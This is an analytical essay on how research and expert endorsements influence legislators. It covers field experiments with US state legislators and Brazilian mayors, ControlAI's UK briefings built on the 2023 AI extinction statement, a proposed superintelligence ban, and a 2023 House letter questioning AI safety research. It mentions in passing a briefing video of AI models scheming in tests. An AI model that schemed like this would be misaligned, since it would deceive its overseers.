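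The setting had changed a great deal by March 2026. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes Democratic state legislators who share bill language and notes on industry lobbying in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". State legislators were introducing thousands of AI bills, and political groups that favour lighter regulation were spending record sums against candidates who wanted stricter rules. A legislator now has more reason to open an email about AI than one did in 2021, but she also receives many more of them. Engagement was lower in states that had already legislated, which suggests that the same emails would do worse now, although those states may have differed from the others in other ways.

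### Research language on social media

In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, named after their method (SCOPE), Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) looked for an effect on what legislators said in public, which might last longer than the effect of clicking on a fact sheet. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, they randomly assigned 3,034 offices of state legislators on health committees to receive research summaries and 1,016 to receive none. They made the first group larger because they thought it wrong to withhold information from more offices than the statistical analysis required.

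Offices in the first group got up to 75 emails, roughly one or two a week. Each contained a short fact sheet and an offer to answer questions, and was sent under the name of the researcher who wrote the fact sheet. The team chose subjects that legislative staff had been asking about, such as drug overdoses and violence during the pandemic. On average, a mailing to the list of about 3,000 offices led to only two substantial contacts, such as a question or a meeting request.

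To measure the effect, the researchers searched legislators' posts about COVID-19 for about 200 phrases associated with research. Offices that received the emails produced 24% more posts containing such phrases (95% confidence interval: 4% to 48%). Over 16 months, legislators in the email group averaged 1.59 of these posts, compared with 1.36 in the control group. About 70% of legislators wrote none. The team estimates that the emails led to 789 extra posts. That is about one post for every 290 emails, if every office received all 75.

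The increase came mainly from technical terms for data and analysis and from concepts that researchers use, such as risk factors and health disparities. Using these concepts resembles what Weiss called conceptual use. Posts that called for or announced new research fell by 69% (the article's abstract gives 31%, which is the ratio between the two groups, not the reduction). Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who had just received plenty of research saw less need for more of it.

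A search for phrases does not show whether a legislator described the research correctly, or whether she cited it to support a position she already held. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the posts for accuracy. Using the word "data" in a post also commits a legislator to much less than putting her name to a bill. Legislators had an unusual reason to talk about science in 2020, so the researchers warn against applying the result to other subjects.

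### Briefings that changed who signed a bill

Zelizer tested whether information changes legislators' positions. He spent two years in the legislature of an unnamed Southern state and worked as an intern for its bipartisan Veterans Caucus. He prepared briefings on 16 veterans' bills and drew four at random for each of 76 legislators, about three quarters of the lower house. He then asked each legislator for a one-to-one meeting, and all 76 accepted.

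Each briefing followed a printed summary of the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and its cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from counting towards the number of courses students could take before losing a state scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought of them. His experiment, like the one on AI, therefore tested information without an endorsement.

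Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they had a briefing and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). This is an increase of over 60%, or about 16 extra signatures for 304 briefings on individual bills. Evidently, some members had not cosponsored bills they were willing to support because they didn't know enough about them.

One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error serious enough to make powerful lobbyists oppose it. The sponsor corrected the error, but only after Zelizer had told some legislators about it. Among legislators without a briefing on the bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Among those with a briefing, cosponsorship was 16 points lower and support in the vote was 17 points lower. On average, only 19 legislators had a briefing on each bill, so 17 points is about three votes, and the result is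 suggestive at best. But it is some evidence that legislators were responding to the content of the briefings and not just trying to please a friendly intern. It also suggests that criticism of an early draft can reduce support for a bill even after the sponsor has fixed the problem.

The briefings mostly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill. They did not persuade those unlikely to support it, so the gap between the two groups widened. This result is compatible with Lee's survey, even though officials there shifted towards findings that didn't suit their side, because a legislator can become slightly less hostile to a bill and still refuse to cosponsor it. A survey detects that small shift, which a count of cosponsors misses.

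### Legislators who heard about a bill from a colleague

Many members of this legislature shared an office with another member, so Zelizer could study cue-taking by testing whether briefing one officemate on a bill made the other more likely to support it. He repeated the experiment the following year with more pairs and combined the results. Having a briefed officemate was nearly 80% as effective as being briefed directly. Legislators who were briefed and also had a briefed officemate were more supportive than the two separate effects would predict.

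This is better evidence of cue-taking than Kingdon's interviews, because the information went to a randomly chosen member of the pair. But the experiment doesn't show whether the first member explained the bill to the second, or whether the second only noticed the first's signature.

The effect appeared for bills that reached the floor but not for bills that died in committee, probably because members look for a cue when they are about to vote. An expert who can brief only a few legislators can therefore reach some of the others through them, but perhaps not until a bill is close to a vote.

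In another experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. The discussions raised both cosponsorship and votes in favour, and cosponsorship rose most among members outside the sponsor's party. Before the discussions, members had been less willing to support the other party's bills than their own ideology would predict, and discussion removed nearly all of this reluctance. The private briefings, by contrast, increased disagreement. Zelizer does not claim to know why, but perhaps members trusted the other party's bills more readily after talking to their supporters in person.

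All of these experiments took place where information was scarce and opposition weak. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented a veterans' group. The legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans some years earlier, after which the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Only one of the 16 bills received any votes against it. Out of caution, Zelizer had chosen subjects with broad support in both parties. Few AI bills are considered under such conditions, and a 60% increase in cosponsorship would be surprising without them.

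### Brazilian mayors who adopted a policy

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) followed a research finding until governments put it into practice. They studied mayors in Brazil, who have considerable power over local policy and can often act without a new law. The policy was to send people letters reminding them to pay their taxes. Such letters cost very little and had worked in several randomised trials.

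In late 2016, a national association of municipalities held a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample to a 45-minute session on how to increase local tax revenue. A presenter explained the research and handed out a summary. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended, compared with less than 1% of the others.

Mayors who chose to attend tended to be younger and better educated, so comparing them directly with those who stayed away would be misleading. The researchers instead compared all invited mayors with all uninvited ones and attributed the difference to those who attended. If an invitation raises adoption by about 4 percentage points and 38% of those invited attend, attending must raise adoption by about 10 points.

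Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors had been invited. They reached at least one official in 81% of them. About 32% of municipalities in the control group used reminders, and a mayor's attendance raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. That is a large effect, but the standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points.

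Other results make a real effect more plausible. The estimate was almost the same when it relied only on the answers of local finance officials, which makes it less likely that mayors merely claimed to use the letters to please the researchers. Attendance had no effect on the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, so the session did more than raise general interest in collecting taxes. Attending mayors and their officials also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work.

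It is unclear whether the evidence itself persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation alone to send the letters might have worked just as well. The session was held under the names of Columbia, Harvard and an association that the mayors trusted, so they were exposed to evidence and authority at the same time. If authority caused most of the effect, this trial would be the best experimental support for expert endorsements among these trials. To test this, researchers would have to give some mayors the recommendation and the same institutional names without the findings.

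A companion experiment on belief let 764 municipal officials buy the results of studies on early childhood programmes with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, though that figure depends on assumptions about how much they valued the tickets. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and the researchers found no sign that they favoured results confirming what they already believed. That agrees with Lee's survey, though about a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates at all.

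The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly enough. By the researchers' rough calculation, a study with eleven times as many participants should have counted about eleven times as much relative to an official's prior opinion, but it counted less than twice as much.

Few policies are easier for an expert to recommend than reminder letters, which are cheap, bring in money that a mayor can spend, and draw few objections. A law that regulates AI companies imposes costs on a well-organised industry and needs a majority in a legislature. I would not expect a 45-minute session to raise the adoption of such a law by 10 points.

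### What a trial of endorsements would need

The two trials that reached the later stages used personal contact and dealt with policies that almost nobody opposed. Four trials are too few to tell how much each factor contributed to the success of these two.

None of the four experiments randomised an endorsement. No honest expert would endorse bills chosen at random, but an advocate with a genuine endorsement could tell a random half of legislators about it, then compare how many in each half cosponsor the bill. An effect on enacted laws would be much harder to detect, because researchers would have to compare bills instead of legislators. If 10% of bills normally pass and expert support raises that to 15%, they would need about 680 bills in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The thousands of AI bills that Axios reports would be enough if their outcomes were independent,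 but legislators are copying each other's language, so many of the bills will succeed or fail together.

| Trial | What the researchers randomised | What they measured | Stage of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff, US state legislators | Content and frame of an email about AI | Clicks, webinar registration and attendance | Attention |
| Scott and colleagues, US state legislators | Up to 75 emails with research summaries | Research language in posts about COVID-19 | Between attention and a public position |
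| Zelizer, one US state legislature | Personal briefings on veterans' bills | Cosponsorship, and votes on one bill | Public position |
| Hjort and colleagues, Brazilian mayors | Invitation to a session on tax reminder letters | Beliefs about the letters and reported use of them | Changed belief and an adopted policy, the nearest equivalent to an enacted law |

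## The 2023 extinction statement in briefings to British parliamentarians

None of those trials tested an expert endorsement, but the non-profit ControlAI has used one, the 2023 consensus statement on AI extinction risk, in well over a hundred meetings with British parliamentarians. Its staff show them the signatures, then ask them to sign ControlAI's own statement. The staff have published detailed accounts of how parliamentarians react.

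### One sentence that names no policy

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence consensus statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories state that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Campaigners now mention Nobel Prize winners among the signatories, although Hinton and Hassabis won their prizes only in 2024.

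The statement gives no probability and proposes no law, so people can sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, and whether they run an AI company or want to shut the AI companies down. This probably helped to attract such a varied list of signatories, but it means the statement shows only that credible people take the risk seriously. Legislators can't learn from it what the signatories think of licensing, compulsory testing or a ban.

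One advocate ran into this problem in May and June 2023, when he had about 50 to 70 meetings on AI risk with staffers in the US Congress. He found them curious and without settled views on AI, but many asked whether he had draft legislation. He later wished he had brought a one-page summary of regulatory ideas from the start. By his own estimate, he mostly got staffers to think more about AI and moved it up their offices' lists of priorities, which can have a hundred other items. This was an effect on attention, the first stage of uptake. He had also listed loss of control and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) among other dangers without emphasising them, whereas ControlAI chose to put extinction first.

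### Why the briefing opens with a list of names

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes her first months as a ControlAI policy adviser. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By her estimate, 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks. Few had anyone to study the subject for them. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

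García Martínez prefers to start by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and then to hand over the list of signatories. If she instead says herself that AI poses an extinction risk, the listener asks how, and she has to defend an alarming claim with very little authority of her own. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are, points out the company heads and waits while the parliamentarian reads. Some remark that even Bill Gates is on the list. Others are surprised or uneasy that the people building the technology signed. She tells them that she felt the same, and asks what could be driving the concern. By then the listener wants to know, and she can explain how developers train AI systems.

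The list of signatories gets MPs to listen to the arguments that follow. Part of its effect may have little to do with expertise. Bill Gates is not an AI scientist, but MPs recognise his name, and so will their constituents if the MPs ever have to justify their position.

Some parliamentarians reply that the chief executives are hyping their product to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but responds that scientists have given the same warning, and that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks. She adds that current and former employees of AI companies have also given it, some of whom were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares. She thus answers doubts about motives with evidence of personal sacrifice. But the chief executives are also the signatories who surprise parliamentarians most, so once someone questions their motives, she has to rely least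 on the names that best catch parliamentarians' attention.

Some objections are unrelated to who signed. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, since that is a board's job. A staffer told the briefer that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". For these objections she uses other material, including a video of AI models scheming in tests and a comparison with the safety rules for bridges, drugs and aircraft. She also brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Since every briefing combines the expert list with some of this material, her experience cannot show how much the list adds.

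### What the supporters signed

ControlAI begins its short, three-paragraph campaign text by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have made the 2023 statement. In the second paragraph, it praises specialised AI for its benefits to science, medicine and public services, then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, it asks the UK to keep the Labour government's promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. PoliticsHome's *Stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025) quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, saying in July 2024 that the government remained committed to AI legislation.

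When ControlAI showed the statement to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign something containing the word "extinction". In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed. She concludes that campaigners should not abandon a central message because a few people dislike it.

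The wording may also explain why the prediction failed. Supporters of this text affirm only that eminent people have said AI could cause human extinction, which is true. The only claim they make about the danger itself is the milder one about security. The request at the end is also easy to support, because a Labour MP can present it as loyalty to the government's promise and an opposition MP can present it as holding the government to account. If a journalist asks about extinction, either can point to the laureates for political cover.

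Signing still carries some risk for parliamentarians, because some journalists and voters will not notice the difference between reporting a warning and making it. García Martínez says that parliamentarians want arguments they can repeat in their own words, since they cannot defend a public position by saying that they heard a good pitch from nice people. In the stages of uptake, signing the text counts as taking a public position, but it is weaker evidence that a parliamentarian's beliefs have changed.

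### How the number of supporters grew

About one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers signed, or about 23. The campaign had passed 100 supporters by December 2025. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 only to their staff. MPs accounted for 42% of the briefings, peers for 35% and members of the devolved legislatures for 22%.

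In her account, the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because they had no colleagues to point to and saw more risk in signing. Numbers then rose steadily with the number of briefings until the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters. After that, each new signature took less effort, because supporters introduced her to colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and MPs saw that people they trusted had already signed. Such cue-taking fits Zelizer's finding that briefing one legislator also influenced that legislator's officemate.

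The published totals confirm that growth sped up after the campaign reached 40 to 50 supporters, but they also suggest that it later slowed. The campaign gained about four supporters a month up to mid-May 2025, about eleven a month from then until December, and about five a month from December to 5 May 2026, when it had 125. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125". ControlAI may have already persuaded most of the parliamentarians who were easy to persuade, or its staff may have moved on from collecting signatures to drafting legislation.

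### How much the briefings caused

Supporters sign publicly, so outsiders can check the total. But almost every other figure comes from the campaign, which has not published how many parliamentarians ignored its emails or declined a meeting. Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who do not. García Martínez's 140 briefings included about 59 with MPs or their staff, covering 9% of the House of Commons. A high success rate in that group is weak evidence about the other 91%. In Zelizer's experiment, by contrast, every legislator he asked for a meeting agreed to one.

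The briefings also had no control group. This matters less for signatures than it would for a law, because nobody can sign a campaign's text unless the campaign exists. In that sense, ControlAI plainly caused most of the signatures. It is much harder to tell whether the briefings changed what lawmakers believed, whether the expert list made the difference, and whether the supporters would have taken up the subject anyway as it became more prominent.

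Some politicians signed without being persuaded in a meeting. An evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, by the user lgonza and a co-author, reports that 48.5% of the politicians who were not yet supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI held at least 160 meetings. If about 160 were with people who had not yet signed, about 78 of the 125 signatures came from those meetings. The other 47 or so would have come from politicians who signed by email or before a meeting began, perhaps because a colleague had already signed.

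The same figures imply that the success rate in meetings rose over time. If a third of the first 70 people signed, about 60% of the later ones must have signed to bring the overall rate to 48.5%. That estimate is rough because the two rates may not count people in quite the same way. García Martínez had had time to improve her pitch, but she could also show newcomers many more names from their own party, and more of the newcomers came through friendly introductions.

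Constituents were also writing to their MPs. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, reports that people have used the group's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers in the United States and the UK. British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 of these by the time of the evaluation, which attributes only five to ten signatures to those emails. The emails may also have made other MPs more willing to accept a meeting, which this estimate would not count. García Martínez herself mentions two outside causes: sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate, and the visible speed of AI development.

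ControlAI could easily test the effect of the expert list by randomly choosing whether each briefing opens with the signatories or the claim. But with 70 briefings of each kind, the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more, such as 58% signing instead of 35%. The opening words of a 45-minute conversation would have to matter a great deal to produce a difference that large.

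### A comparison with eight other campaigns

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight earlier or current British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote the evaluation. They disclose this conflict of interest and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft before publication. They conclude that further funding for the campaign would be an excellent investment. This is an endorsement from an interested party, but the underlying figures are useful.

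Counting only MPs changes the comparison with parliamentary campaigns. Of ControlAI's 125 supporters, 32 are members of devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords.

| Campaign and duration | What it asked for | Supporters | MPs among them | MPs gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 16 months | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 | about 46 | 2.9 |
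| Zero Hour, about 5.5 years | Support for a Climate and Nature Bill | 246 | 192 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, about 12 months | A referendum on membership of the European Union | 87 | 87 | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 3.5 years | A climate change law | 412 | 412 | 9.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network, 15 years | Agreement with broad environmental principles | over 130 at its peak | over 130 | 0.7 |

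By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs as fast as Zero Hour, which lgonza considers probably ControlAI's closest equivalent, and much more slowly than the People's Pledge, which had about as many people working on Parliament. The evaluation counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates her first briefings to September, and counting from September would lower ControlAI's rate by about a fifth. Two of the other comparison campaigns did not recruit parliamentarians; one collected pledges from local councillors and the other from voters.

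The authors have a good answer to part of this criticism. In 2011 the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, public support of 61% and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, whereas ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and most members had never considered its subject. When it began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. Its team of about three went on to win the support of about 46 MPs, which was impressive even if it was not a record.

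The evaluation also rates ControlAI's request as demanding, on a level with Zero Hour's. That rating seems too high, since Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill and ControlAI's text names none. The Big Ask asked for less, because MPs only had to sign an early day motion, a formal motion that the House rarely debates, but it has the best legislative record in the table. The government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months after the launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. Around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition. The campaign's success probably owed more to that public pressure than to how much it asked of each MP.

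### From signatures to debates

ControlAI meant the signatures to lead to further steps, and supporters did begin to raise superintelligence in Parliament. Another campaign, PauseAI, was also encouraging them. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record, the MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two PauseAI members for helping to prepare it.

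The House of Lords held two debates the following month. In the first, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The same record includes a speaker who said a book had started his lifelong interest in the subject, which he first raised as a hereditary peer in his twenties. Some of the campaign's success may be due to members like him, who were already interested and mainly needed an occasion to speak.

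The second debate was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Soon afterwards, Lord Hunt argued for one in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, largely by appealing to other people's authority. He cited Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists who had called for a prohibition, as well as Amodei, the government's AI Security Institute, the head of MI5 and the International AI Safety Report, which ministers also cite. Boswell calls this the substantiating use of expertise.

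Ministers used experts to support a different conclusion. In the first Lords debate, the government cited considerable debate over when superintelligence might arrive, and a project of up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). In a written answer two months earlier, it had said that the possibility "must be taken seriously", while noting that existing rules already cover AI. This fits Weiss's account of the tactical use of research, though the government may also have been sincerely unsure. The 2023 statement does little to counter such a reply, because it gives no date and proposes no particular law.

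### An amendment and a bill

One parliamentarian told García Martínez, halfway through an explanation, that he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She then began to mention practical next steps earlier in her briefings. The campaign also moved from binding regulation in general to specific legislation, which the expert signatories had not endorsed.

The first proposal was an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the group's help, and MPs from three parties tabled it in March 2026. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale harm to human life. ControlAI pointed out in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the amendment could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first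 time. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports.

Sobel then introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had written it with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK, with large fines or imprisonment for offenders, and would require the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI system able to seriously damage national security because it can displace or circumvent the relevant human authorities.

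A developer may not know whether a system meets that definition until it exists, and by then a ban on developing it would be too late. Much therefore depends on the bill's other main provision, which would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. For this provision to be viable, officials would have to identify precursors without hampering ordinary AI research, and Hinton's and Bengio's signatures from 2023 are not evidence about whether they could.

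The 2023 signatories also disagree about a ban on superintelligent AI. An open letter of October 2025 called for one, and Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, stresses its signatories' political range, from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice. But Altman and Amodei, who signed the 2023 statement, called in September 2026 for AI companies to pace their development. Miotti answers that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. An MP who supports the bill can therefore cite the two company heads as acknowledging the danger, but not as supporting a ban.

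Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers nevertheless signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The campaign had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so most of them may have been willing to move from endorsing a general text to backing a specific ban, although some of the letter's signatories may not have been among the 93.

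### What usually happens to such bills

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government called a ban the wrong approach but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which an individual MP introduces without the government. Such bills very rarely become law without ministers' support, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable. MPs often introduce them to draw attention to a subject.

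Opponents can block a private member's bill without winning a vote. On the Fridays set aside for these bills, one whose turn for debate has not come by the afternoon can advance only if no MP shouts "Object". Westminster Brief records that MPs objected to Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill in 2025 and that the House put off the debate until 29 May 2026. A new session of Parliament had begun by then, and private members' bills do not carry over between sessions. The support of 192 MPs, gathered over several years, was not enough. For an earlier AI bill from the House of Lords, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists nothing after the first reading, the formal introduction.

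Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November 2026, but MPs probably didn't debate it that day. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate planned for six days later, led by Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. That description would be wrong if MPs had already debated Sobel's bill. The bill had reached the fourth stage of uptake, an introduced bill, and had little prospect of reaching the fifth.

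ControlAI has had much less contact with ministers, who decide which bills have a realistic chance of passing in Britain. The evaluation found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The evaluation acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, since the campaign concentrated on backbenchers.

Burnham's position changed markedly near the end of 2026. He told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, and he announced a cabinet committee on AI and plans for an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* cites a briefing from the AI Security Institute and his conversations with the leaders of AI companies as the grounds. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the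 government was treating as AI-enabled, had added to the urgency. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office months earlier and may have made him more receptive, but Burnham also had his own access to experts. Two days before the hearing he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis, both of whom had signed the statement in 2023.

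## The 2023 House committee letter and the suspicion that experts want funding

Some of the parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed suspected that company heads had signed the 2023 statement to attract investment. Six leaders of the Science Committee in the US House of Representatives, three Republicans and three Democrats, had already raised a different objection. In a letter of 14 December 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, they warned that much AI safety research was of poor quality and asked how NIST would choose which researchers to fund.

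In the letter, the members questioned the quality of the research and how NIST was awarding money. They did not accuse researchers of inventing risks to win grants. Press reports connected the letter with a wider suspicion, which the members did not express, that experts warn about AI because they or their backers gain from it.

### What the members wrote

Six weeks earlier, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI that gave NIST several new tasks. A new AI Safety Institute within the agency was to write technical guidance and fund outside research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that the members applauded NIST's work on AI. They did not object to the institute, but they thought the state of the research would make NIST's job harder.

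The signers' main criticism appears in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), an announcement from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, one of the signers. They wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and that researchers seldom revised them in response to criticism from specialists. They added that the field disagreed about its own scope and definitions, and that outside groups were often secretive or gave no evidence for their claims. They cited the 2023 extinction statement as an example of claims without evidence. A footnote listed a report on AI and biological weapons, published by the think tank RAND without academic peer review.

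The extinction statement is an odd example, since nobody presented it as research. But the members' reaction shows a limit of such statements. Many British politicians kept listening to ControlAI because of the list of signatories, while legislators who oversee federal science wanted to see studies supporting the statement.

The charge of self-reference is more serious. If researchers mostly rely on each other's reports, ten reports may contain little more evidence than one. The lack of peer review is less specific to AI safety, because AI researchers of all kinds post results online before independent specialists check them. A journal can also take longer to review a study than a company takes to replace the model tested in the study. The committee members preferred to accept delay, writing that good tests could take years to develop and that NIST should not rush the work.

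They asked NIST for a briefing on how it would award the money. They also expected it to hold AI safety researchers to the same scientific standards as anyone else with a federal grant.

### The reported grant to RAND

The members had reason to worry about how NIST was awarding the grants. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico report on the letter, traces the dispute to 2 November 2023. That day, according to a spokesperson for Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, NIST told committee staff that it intended to fund two outside groups, apparently without competition or public notice. NIST did not mention this plan at a public session on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

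An AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company, both unnamed, told Politico that one of the two groups was RAND. The letter doesn't name either group, and Lucas's spokesperson would not confirm that RAND was one of them. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not decided anything. It is unclear whether RAND ever received such a grant.

The same two sources said people on the committee were also concerned about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

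The foundation gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). It gave another $10 million in May for biosecurity work, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation of October 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a further $10.5 million in October. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend the combined $26 million at his discretion. Matheny was also one of five trustees with a role in overseeing the AI company Anthropic, though RAND said he had no financial interest in it.

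Nine months after the House letter, Senator Ted Cruz openly made the accusation that the House members had not. In a letter to Matheny on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), he linked RAND's advice to its donors and to AI companies that, in his view, benefited from Biden's order. He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate the month before. RAND had also admitted helping to draft the order. This is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but it does not show why RAND held those views. Cruz also strongly opposed the order, and in much of his letter he accused the administration of planning to censor speech.

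### A bill from the letter's authors

The House members still saw a role for the government in AI safety. In September 2024, three of the letter's signers, Lucas, Zoe Lofgren and Jay Obernolte, joined Ted Lieu in introducing U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would have given the institute a basis in law and renamed it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, with no power to regulate.

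Several provisions matched the concerns in the letter. The centre was to advance "measurement science" and work on common definitions. Its staff and outside partners would have had to follow rules on scientific integrity, and anyone could have reported violations anonymously. The letter may not have led to any of these provisions, since the integrity rules already existed for federal science agencies. But legislators who think a field's research is weak can respond by funding better research.

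The committee approved the bill two days after its introduction. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its supporters. The bill authorised $10 million for 2025, slightly less than Open Philanthropy's gift to RAND in October 2023. Lofgren told the committee that the bill "significantly underfunds" the work, FedScoop reported. It did not become law. In February 2025, after President Trump had revoked Biden's order, Obernolte said he planned to reintroduce it (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*).

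The research institute Data & Society used the legislators' doubts about one group of experts to support its own advice. In its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), it cited the letter when urging NIST to develop AI safety methods that were empirically sound and protected people's rights.

### Whether grants reward alarm

Researchers who predict a catastrophe may find it easier to get money for studying it. The best direct evidence for this suspicion comes from biosecurity. Nancy Connell worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy funded. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another Politico article, she says her superiors there repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on catastrophic biological risks, explicitly to get more of the foundation's grants.

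The centre replied that it had worked on large-scale biological threats long before the foundation's first grant in 2016, and that the foundation had not paid it to study threats to human existence. This is one former employee's account against her employer's, and it is not about AI. Other researchers made similar complaints anonymously because they feared losing funding. If that fear is justified, the public evidence will understate the problem, but nobody can properly check an anonymous complaint.

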